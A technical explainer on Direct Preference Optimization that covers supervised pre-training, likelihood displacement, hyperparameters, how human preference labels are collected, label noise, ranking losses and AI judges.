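DPO teaches a model little about what the two responses in a pair have in common. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weight. If both responses use the right format and stop at a sensible point, the two effects largely cancel on those features, so the model has to learn them beforehand, from SFT.

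SFT also has to make responses like those in the pairs reasonably probable. Suppose the SFT model would write a good answer once in a billion samples and an ordinary answer nearly always. Under the formula for the best policy, the two become equally likely if the good answer's reward is higher by about 21 at β = 1, or by about 2 at β = 0.1. A difference of 2 is plausible, but pairs sampled from this model would almost never include the good answer.

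### Which examples to use

SFT data are representative if they resemble the later preference pairs, and the model's eventual use, in their prompts, tasks, length and style. Small details of format also matter. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) saved each SFT checkpoint with the template that marks conversation turns, and reused that template for DPO. Length is easy to get wrong, because Hugging Face's library cuts the combined prompt and response to 1,024 tokens by default, so DPO would not train on the endings of long answers.

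Accurate examples can still be unrepresentative. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find security flaws in C and C++ code. A larger model wrote two sets of example analyses. For the first set, it saw only the code, and a judge model discarded the wrong analyses. For the second, it also saw the known flaw and its patch. The second set relied on information that the small model would not have at test time, and after training on it, the small model reported flaws that were not in the code. The model trained on the first set scored about three times as high.

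Developers usually take the examples from one of three places:

- **Separate demonstrations** can cover tasks that the preference pairs lack.
- **All the chosen responses** bring the policy closer to the preference data, which is the DPO paper's advice when the model that wrote the data is unavailable.
- **A subset of the chosen responses** is the recommendation of OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for users of its fine-tuning service.

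OpenAI reasons that the model then already favours the preferred answers, so DPO can make smaller and more stable updates. The guide doesn't compare this with the alternatives, and its example applies DPO directly to GPT-4.1 mini, a finished assistant. Using a subset may also help because DPO then works partly on prompts whose answers the model hasn't memorised.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. When SFT and DPO used the same 131 poems, DPO raised the score for overlap with the original text by 0.19 points. When each stage used a different half of the poems, DPO raised the score by 0.28 points. Scores varied by about that much between random seeds, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to use the same poems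 for both stages or different ones.

### Leaving SFT out, or doing more of it

Feng and Yang also tested whether DPO needs SFT. The model had to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. In each preference pair, the correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy and DPO alone reached 89.46%. Starting DPO after three epochs of SFT (an epoch is one pass through the data) gave 89.77%, and starting it after nine gave 90.05%. Each figure comes from one run, and they don't treat the differences as significant.

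We can learn little about chatbots from this near-tie. With only two possible labels, the model gives both a substantial probability from the start, and raising one lowers the other. The loss that Feng and Yang print also has no reference model, and for two labels and β = 1 it is algebraically identical to the SFT loss. The two methods should therefore score about the same in that case, but the equivalence does not hold for open-ended writing.

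Li and colleagues' experiment is more informative because their model wrote long analyses. They ran SFT for one to five epochs, sampled eight responses per prompt from the SFT model, had a judge label them, and trained on the resulting pairs. They scored the model by the percentage of cases in which it both found the flaw in the vulnerable code and recognised that the patched version no longer had it.

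| Training of Qwen3-4B | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 7.45 |
| SFT | 14.95 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.94 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 21.08 |

In this task, DPO did not make up for a short supervised stage. Starting DPO from the five-epoch checkpoint gave a score 34.9% higher than starting from the one-epoch checkpoint. If the score of 16.94 in the table is for the five-epoch version, the one-epoch version scored about 12.6, which is lower than the best model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

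With GRPO, the model that started from five epochs of SFT scored 9.1% lower than the one that started from three, and the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right fell sharply. Li and colleagues conclude that too much SFT leaves too little variety in the model's outputs for it to explore. They did not test repeated rounds of DPO, but those also depend on varied samples, so the best amount of SFT for one offline round may be too much for several rounds.

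The learning rate of SFT matters as well as its duration. Mahadik and colleagues tried five SFT learning rates on Qwen3 models of five sizes. No moderate rate was best in every case, but the highest, 0.0005, was consistently poor. They scored the models before DPO, so the results don't show which rate best prepares a model for DPO. The kind of examples can also limit how much SFT is useful. Olmo 3's developers found that more SFT hurt their model while DPO helped.

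Results from very small models transfer poorly to larger models. Feng and Yang limit their conclusions to models of GPT-2's size and small datasets. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine DPO settings at every model size. The ranking for models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters ran opposite to the ranking for models of 4 to 14 billion. At 0.6 billion, two AI judges did not agree on which settings were better, but from 1.7 billion upwards they agreed closely.

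### When the chosen response becomes less probable

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, lowering the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 10 gives a margin of 0.9. This change cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.34 but makes the chosen response 2.7 times less probable.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, they trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.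 When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". Long responses and conflicting examples can't explain these results, because the runs had neither.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a network represents words. The model computes a hidden vector from the prompt and compares it with a vector for each possible next word. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. For example, words could be placed on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". A step in that direction changes the score of "Yes" by +0.5, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Never" by −0.75. The step raises the score of "No"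 relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen and the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more probability as the group's score rose. The number of characters two responses share did not predict the effect.

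They then tried to make two assistants refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per request from each model and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

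These pairs were on-policy, and the damage did not occur when Razin and colleagues used responses that various other models had written and people had labelled. But it also disappeared when they kept only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES. So the damage came from pairs whose two responses were too similar, which a well-behaved model readily produces when it answers a prompt twice.

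### Why unlikely rejected responses do damage

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another cause, which affects off-policy data more. They call it the squeezing effect. A model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. A training step that lowers the probability of one word also raises the score of every other word in proportion to that word's current probability. The most likely word therefore gains most. Here are four possible next words and the result of one large step against either D or A:

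| Word | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The step against D frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains nine, because B and C shrink too. If B was the chosen word, it has lost almost half its probability. The step against A has the opposite effect, and all the other words gain. (A real DPO update also pushes the chosen word up, which offsets part of this.)

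Responses from another model tend to contain words that are unlikely under the policy, as in the step against D, whereas the policy's own responses tend to contain likely words. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason why on-policy DPO often works better. The squeezing effect and Razin and colleagues' result therefore support using different data, because training on off-policy pairs risks pushing down responses that are already improbable, while on-policy pairs risk being too alike.

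Ren and Sutherland also found that the probability of chosen responses falls further during DPO after longer SFT, which concentrates probability on fewer words. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that DPO gained from five epochs. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues sampled their pairs from the SFT model, so the rejected responses were not improbable. Someone using a public dataset has more reason to keep SFT short.

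Another option is to include the rejected responses in the SFT data, which raises their probability before DPO lowers it. In Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), this slowed the decline in the other responses' probability during DPO.

Later measurements also show that displacement is common and can be large. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, a 410-million-parameter model's log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and 26.35 for rejected ones, while it rose by 5.85 for the model's most likely output. A fall of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found severe falls for many of 92,900 chosen summaries after one epoch on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same pattern on test prompts, so displacement is not confined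 to the training pairs.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has still improved many assistants, which suggests that displacement is often benign in general instruction following. Pushing down rejected responses may even help DPO generalise better than SFT. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the chosen and rejected halves of the loss and found that the rejected half influenced behaviour outside the training distribution late in training. A fall in the chosen log-probability is a reason to read the model's new outputs, especially where a wrong answer is the opposite of a right one.

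### Adding an SFT term to the loss

The usual remedy is to keep some supervised training going during DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The added term penalises any fall in the probability of the chosen response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, the log probability of the chosen response fell by 1, so a λ of 0.1 would add 0.1 to the loss, while the DPO part had reduced the loss by 0.35. Hugging Face's library lets users combine the two losses with any weights, but leaves out the SFT term by default.

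In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering out similar pairs raised refusals further. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which also used the term, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while that of the rejected ones fell to −14.2. The term kept the reward of the chosen responses near zero without limiting how far that of the rejected ones fell. The study had no run without the term, so it can't show how far the reward of the chosen responses would otherwise have fallen.

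The term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, so it suits pairs whose chosen responses are worth copying. It is a drawback when they are mediocre, because plain DPO uses them only as the better half of a comparison and the model can learn to produce better ones.

### The reference model and β

The DPO loss allows any reference model that assigns probabilities to the responses, not only the SFT model. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tried stronger models as the reference. This helped only when the stronger model was similar to the model being trained, probably in architecture or pretraining data. They also tried training without a reference model, but none of these versions beat DPO with a well-chosen β.

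A developer can also update the reference model during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a fixed reference as stable but potentially limiting, and cites a comparison in which an updated one gave better results. Hugging Face's library has an option for this, which by default blends the current policy into the reference every 512 steps.

For β, Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback and measured their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. (The adjustment offsets the judge's liking for long answers.)

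| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the common default of 0.1, but only slightly larger than values that harmed performance. Tulu 2 performed best at 0.02, but at 0.01 it performed worse than it did without DPO.

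Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that a small β helps because the model must then move further from the reference to reach the same reward margin. At β = 0.1, Mistral's implicit reward ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model gave the better response the higher probability in only 49.5% of them. At β = 0.01, it did so in 60.5%. SFT models often prefer the worse response before DPO begins. If that response leads by 10 units of log-probability, a reward margin of 0.7 shifts the gap by only 7 units at β = 0.1, which leaves the worse response ahead. At β = 0.01, the same margin requires a shift of 70 units, which is enough to reverse the preference.

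### Learning rate, epochs and length normalisation

Mahadik and colleagues varied β and the learning rate together while training Qwen3 models for one epoch on about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public dataset. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting scored 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, but the worst settings produced models that scored below the SFT model.

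At every model size, β = 0.01 gave the best overall results across the benchmarks. That was the smallest value tested, so the optimum may be lower. The best learning rate for chat generally fell as models grew, though not steadily. At 4 billion parameters, it was 4 × 10⁻⁷, while the best rate for tests with fixed answers was five times higher.

When Mahadik and colleagues switched the preference pairs to UltraFeedback, the best setting from the first dataset was the worst of the nine they tried at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models now did best at the highest learning rate tested. This may be partly because UltraFeedback gave only 469 updates per epoch, compared with 2,031 for the first dataset. They trained each setting only once, so some of the differences are probably noise.

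The loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to which setting was best for chat. The setting with the lowest loss was, on average, more than halfway from the best to the worst. Short trial runs worked better, because the ranking of settings after 30% of training already resembled the final one at every size.

The number of epochs varies in practice. Hugging Face's default is three, OpenAI's example uses two, and Mahadik and colleagues used one. Ren and Sutherland's analysis gives a reason to be cautious about using more, since long training on fixed pairs keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already improbable.

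Length normalisation divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Without it, if every token becomes 1% more likely, a 400-token response gains about 4 units of log-probability and a 100-token response about 1, so length alone can create a margin. Normalisation removes this length effect but changes the scale of β. For 200-token responses, β = 0.1 with normalisation has the same effect as β = 0.0005 without it, so values from the two versions aren't directly comparable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* combines normalisation with an SFT term, so its results don't isolate the effect of either.

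Hugging Face's library leaves length normalisation off by default. OpenAI suggests starting with β around 1, though its own example uses 0.1, which is also Hugging Face's default. Both values are well above those that did best in the two studies of β on 4- to 14-billion-parameter models. The best settings change with the dataset, so an experiment that compares two sources of preference pairs at the same settings may partly measure which source those settings suit better.

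## Studies of collecting human preferences

Generating two responses costs very little, but paying a person to compare them costs much more. How developers collect labels also affects how many are wrong, and DPO treats every label as correct.

### Choosing prompts and sampling responses

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how NVIDIA collected 40,476 human comparisons for a public dataset. They took prompts from two archives of real chatbot conversations and sampled them by topic, complexity and language. About 46% of the comparisons are general requests, 22% are about coding, 20% are in languages other than English, and 12% are about science, engineering and mathematics. Many prompts are follow-up questions, so the annotators saw the earlier conversation and judged only the last response.

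For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 wrote the responses. These pairs are off-policy for almost anyone who downloads them. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, instead collected on-policy pairs by sampling eight responses per prompt from their SFT checkpoint at a temperature of 0.7 and grouping them at random into four pairs. (Temperature controls how varied the samples are. Below 1, the model favours its most likely words more than usual.)

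Sampling at a very low temperature produces nearly identical responses, which annotators struggle to tell apart. Training on such pairs also risks likelihood displacement. Sampling from several models or checkpoints gives clearer differences, though some of these will be only in length and style.

### Guidelines, order and strength of preference

Guidelines define what "better" means for annotators. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, and allowed web searches but no help from language models. For coding, they told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. They tested the resulting reward models on JudgeBench, which measures whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A reward model trained only on the coding comparisons was right on 54.8% of the coding problems, where guessing gives 50%, and the same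 model trained on the general comparisons was right on 59.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the coding labels favor readable code, while JudgeBench measures only correctness. A policy trained with DPO on such labels would learn the same preferences.

Annotators may favour whichever of two responses they see first, so developers randomise the order and then check the average preference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The average was −0.003 with a standard deviation of 1.95, so position had almost no overall effect.

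A graded scale lets developers drop weak preferences or give strong ones more weight, but annotators use scales differently. In the general, scientific and coding parts, scores clustered around −2 and 2, while in the multilingual part they clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues could not identify the cause, because a different company had supplied the multilingual annotators and the multilingual prompts were older and possibly easier.

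*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks annotators which of two preferences is stronger. Randomly flipping up to half of these labels lowered the correlation scores of models trained with DPO but barely changed how often they identified the better response. Mislabeling which preference is stronger therefore seems less harmful than mislabeling which response is better.

Human preference datasets rarely offer a "no preference" option, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because that answer seems to carry no information about the pair. Without this option, annotators have to choose arbitrarily between equally good responses. HelpSteer3-Preference has no such option, but some of its averaged scores round to zero. Wang and colleagues published those pairs but left them out of reward model training. The standard DPO loss also needs a chosen and a rejected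 response, so a developer would have to drop these pairs from DPO training.

### Checking quality and measuring agreement

Annotators who are tired or lack expertise sometimes answer at random to save effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that such answers are hard to detect because preference tasks often have no true label to check against, and because it is hard to judge any one annotator from the quality of the final model.

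More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions annotated HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts and work experience as software engineers for coding prompts. Three to five people judged each pair of responses. Wang and colleagues then removed every pair for which anyone had marked neither response as valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to each other and discarded the pair if those scores differed by more than 2.

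After this filtering, agreement was very high, with a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.89. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting penalises large differences more. The published labels are therefore consistent, but the figure overstates how often people agree, because the filtering removes dissenting scores. Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The rule keeps 1, 2 and 2 and records a clear preference for the second response, though two of the five people preferred the first.

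Two well-known collections from 2022 had lower agreement. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt and agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose between two responses during a conversation and updated its models roughly weekly with the new preferences, so later comparisons used responses from newer models. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues consider Anthropic's data low in quality by later standards because weaker models wrote the responses and there were few checks on the annotators.

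If each pair has a right answer and two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, an agreement rate of 73% means that each is wrong about 16% of the time, not 27%. The majority label from three such annotators would be wrong only about 7% of the time. Collecting several labels per pair reduces random errors, but it can't correct a bias that all the annotators share.

Before training, developers set aside some comparisons as a test set. They should split the data by prompt, because several pairs often share a prompt or a response. If related pairs are split between the training and test sets, a model can score well on the test by memorising.

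### Pairs, rankings and edits

Annotators can do more than choose between two responses:

| Format | What the annotator does | What it yields for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | Picks the better of two | One pair |
| Graded pair | Also records how much better it is | One pair with a strength |
| Ranking of K | Orders all K responses | K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or one ranking |
| Best and worst of K | Marks the two extremes | 2K − 3 pairs |
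| Edit | Picks the better of two, then improves it | Three pairs |

Ranking four responses A, B, C and D gives six pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because A over B and B over C imply A over C. Six separate yes-or-no labels have 64 possible combinations, and only 24 of those are consistent rankings. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If an annotator puts the worst response first, three of the six are wrong.

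Marking only the best and worst of four responses determines the preference in every pair except the middle two, or five of the six pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends full rankings partly because ordering five responses takes less time than judging all ten pairs separately. The time saving is plausible, but the guide gives no measurements.

In the edit format, which Meta used for Llama 3, the edited response ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one. An edit can add an improvement that the model would rarely produce itself, so edits can cover responses that sampling misses. But the edited and original responses may be almost identical, which again risks displacement.

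### The loss for whole rankings

DPO can train on a ranking directly through the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator first picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each choice has a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's score. As in the Bradley-Terry model, replacing each score with the reward expression from DPO's derivation makes the terms $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel at every step. If $y_1$ is the best response and $y_K$ the worst, the loss is

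$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

With K = 2 responses, this ranking loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Suppose four responses, from best to worst, have implicit rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.4. The probability of picking the best response from all four is then about 0.39, the second from the remaining three about 0.42, and the third from the last two about 0.60. Multiplying these gives the whole ranking a probability of about 9.8%, and the loss is about 2.33. At the first training step, all the implicit rewards are zero, so each of the 24 rankings has a probability of about 4.2% and the loss is about 3.18.

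If annotators mark only the best response, the loss keeps only the first term of the sum, which is the form that *STAIF* (2026) uses. The formats also differ in how strongly they push each response up or down. This table gives the push on each response's log-probability at the first training step, scaled so that the best response gets 1:

| Training signal | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
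| Best against worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| All six pairs | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1 | 0.56 | −0.11 | −1.44 |
| Only the best marked | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The Plackett-Luce loss pushes the worst response down harder than it pushes the best one up, because the worst response loses at all three steps. According to Ren and Sutherland's analysis, this could harm the policy if another model wrote the worst response and the policy already assigns it a low probability.

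### Rankings tested against pairs

In an early comparison, *LiPO* (2024) found that the Plackett-Luce loss did no better than ordinary DPO on ranked data. The paper suggests that the loss enforces the exact order without taking into account how much better one response is than the next. A ranking loss that used the sizes of these differences did best.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They then tested how well the models' scores ranked four responses to new prompts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 when half the pairs are in the right order, and −1 for the reverse order.

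| Training rankings | 0.6B, DPO | 0.6B, Plackett-Luce | 8B, DPO | 8B, Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Two closest neighbours swapped in every ranking | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| A lower response moved to first place in every ranking | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

With correct labels, the ranking loss helped the larger model but not the smaller one. Swapping responses of nearly equal quality did little harm, but putting a worse response first in every ranking removed most of the gains from either method. Annotators' mistakes therefore matter far more when the responses differ clearly in quality.

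These scores measure how well a model orders existing responses, which may differ from how well it writes. In a second experiment, the policy generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses in 25.0% of cases after training on pairs and in 23.8% after training on rankings of four. To allow for ranking errors, Wu, Qian and colleagues then gave a 5% weight in the loss to the ranking that is least likely under the model. This raised the win rates to 27.7% for pairs and 28.9% for rankings of four.

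The case for rankings therefore depends mostly on saving annotators' time. A developer who has rankings can split them into pairs and use the ordinary loss without giving up much.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive how label errors shift DPO's optimum. If a share $q$ of the labels on a pair favours the first response, the loss is lowest when the difference in implicit rewards is

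$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response. With accurate labels, the optimal margin is about 2.2. If 20% of the labels flip at random, $q$ falls to 74% and the margin to about 1.05. The margin is about 0.32 if 40% of the labels flip, and zero if 50% do. Random error rates below 50% therefore weaken the preference without reversing it, much as a larger β would.

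Real differences in taste have a similar effect, though nobody has made a mistake. If 60% of people prefer one style, DPO should learn a small margin in its favour. A systematic error, such as a bias towards long answers, is worse because it can make DPO favour the wrong response.

In a real dataset, most pairs have only one label, and DPO's gradient weights can give a wrong label more influence than a correct one. Suppose the policy already prefers the better response by a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of about 0.12, and a mislabelled one about 0.88. If 20% of such pairs are mislabelled, their total weight exceeds that of the correct 80%, so the margin shrinks until the two totals are equal, at about 1.4.

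In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how errors in preference labels affect the trained model. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on summaries and dialogue, using pairs of responses sampled from its own SFT checkpoint. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct so that they could introduce a known share of errors, then measured how often the trained model beat the SFT model.

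- Below 30% errors, each additional 10 percentage points of errors reduced the win rate by less than 10 points.
- Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points.
- At 45%, DPO still improved on the SFT model, but at 50% it made the model worse.

They compared random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from an inaccurate reward model. All three had similar effects at the same error rate. These errors were all unsystematic, so the experiment doesn't show that a consistent bias would be as harmless at low rates. Increasing β or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) didn't help, but removing pairs with uncertain labels helped with some kinds of errors.

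A later theoretical analysis, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), also finds that the risk of error on new data rises towards one half as the share of wrong labels approaches one half. It adds that training is more sensitive to wrong labels when good and bad responses are poorly separated.

Repeated rounds can make the problem worse. In *TPMM-DPO*, the win rate of standard iterative DPO rose from 58.2% to 63.9% over the rounds with correct labels. At a noise ratio of 0.7, it fell from 49.2% after the first round to 42.8% after the third. If the noise ratio is the fraction of labels that were flipped, most labels in that run were wrong, so some decline was inevitable. The result still shows that later rounds don't repair errors made in earlier ones.

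### Losses designed for noisy labels

Qu and colleagues tested five alternatives to the DPO loss on Llama-2-7B after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same flipped data. On summarization with 20% flips, the results were:

| Method | Wins against DPO | Losses against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO (softens every label) | 14% | 36% |
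| IPO (aims for a fixed margin) | 10% | 52% |
| rDPO (corrects the loss for a known error rate) | 45% | 13% |
| Dr. DPO (reduces the influence of suspicious pairs) | 55% | 11% |
| PACMR-DPO (learns a weight for each pair) | 62% | 14% |

The last method, Qu and colleagues' own, adjusts the weights so that the model judges a pair the same way after the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct summarization pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped on dialogue, the weights barely differed, averaging 0.52 and 0.50. A much simpler rule, which weighted each pair by how strongly the model agreed with its label, did about as well on summarization with 30% flipped but worse in most other settings.

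Robust losses, which are designed to tolerate label errors, can do worse than ordinary DPO when the labels are correct. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), models translated health workers' priorities into reward functions. With correct labels, ordinary DPO scored 55.0 and two robust methods scored 40.0 and 35.3. At a noise level of 0.3, ordinary DPO fell to 45.0, while the robust methods rose to 54.8 and 63.9. A developer should estimate the error rate, for example by having people relabel a sample, before replacing the standard loss.

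### Choosing which pairs to label

Many developers sample two responses per prompt and label that pair. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many more responses and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. The method selects these pairs before any labelling begins, which suits annotation companies that work in large batches.

Let $J$ be the KL-regularised goal from DPO's derivation, $\hat\pi_n$ the policy that DPO produces from $n$ labelled pairs, and $D$ the rule for choosing them. Han and colleagues prove that, once $n$ is large enough,

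$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) \;\le\; \frac{\text{constant}}{n}\; \mathrm{tr}\big(I\, \Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the two responses in the selected pairs differ in each direction of the model's parameters. The dagger marks a generalised inverse. The Fisher information matrix $I$ measures how much the policy's outputs change in each direction. The bound is small when the pairs differ most in the directions that most affect the outputs. A matching lower bound, for an average over possible best policies, shows that no other estimation method could improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

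Suppose there are two independent features, accuracy and tone, and each pair differs in one of them. Suppose also that accuracy has nine times the weight of tone in $I$. If a share $p$ of the labels goes to pairs that differ in accuracy, the trace is $9/p + 1/(1-p)$. An even split gives 20, and so does putting 90% of the labels on accuracy. The trace is smallest at 75%, where it is 16, so reaching the same bound takes 20% fewer labels than with either of those splits. With no labels on tone, the bound is infinite.

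The ideal selection depends on the best policy, which is unknown in advance. Han and colleagues use the reference model in its place and prove that this works well if the two are close. In simulations, this selection performed almost as well as the ideal one. Choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference model did poorly, even with more labels. Labeling ordinary on-policy samples can therefore waste annotators' time, because they mostly compare responses that the model already gives often. In another simulation, the method's shortfall from the best policy was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier selection method, and 58% to 61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO.

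Han and colleagues also tested the method on language models. For film reviews, they trained GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons. In one test they selected the comparisons from 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and in another from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both tests, the selected comparisons gave higher reward than arbitrary pairs at the same distance from the reference model.

For dialogue, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on a selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4.1 compared its answers with the dataset's chosen responses and preferred them more often than those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. But the comparisons already had labels and another model had written the responses, so the test shows only that some existing pairs are more useful than others. The review experiment is closer to the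 proposal, though its model is small and arbitrary selection is an easy baseline to beat.

### Human labels and AI judges

An AI judge costs one cent or less per judgment, according to *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026). Judging all 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference once would therefore cost about $400 at most. NVIDIA's annotators made at least 121,000 judgments for that dataset. The low price matters most for on-policy training, which needs new labels in every round.

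AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least on general chat. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates and found 19% to 37% for crowdworkers and 15% to 34% for AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. On other data, AI judges' error rates ranged from 22% on Reddit summaries to about 41% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. These figures are from 2024 or earlier. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes that even the best judges deviate systematically from people.

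The average agreement rate doesn't show what kind of errors an LLM judge makes. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) lists known biases towards long responses, responses in a certain position, leniency and an authoritative tone. People have biases too, but those of thousands of annotators are likely to be more varied, while a developer who uses one judge for every pair repeats the same bias across the whole dataset. A judge can also score the same response differently each time. Averaging several scores reduces that variation but doesn't remove the bias.

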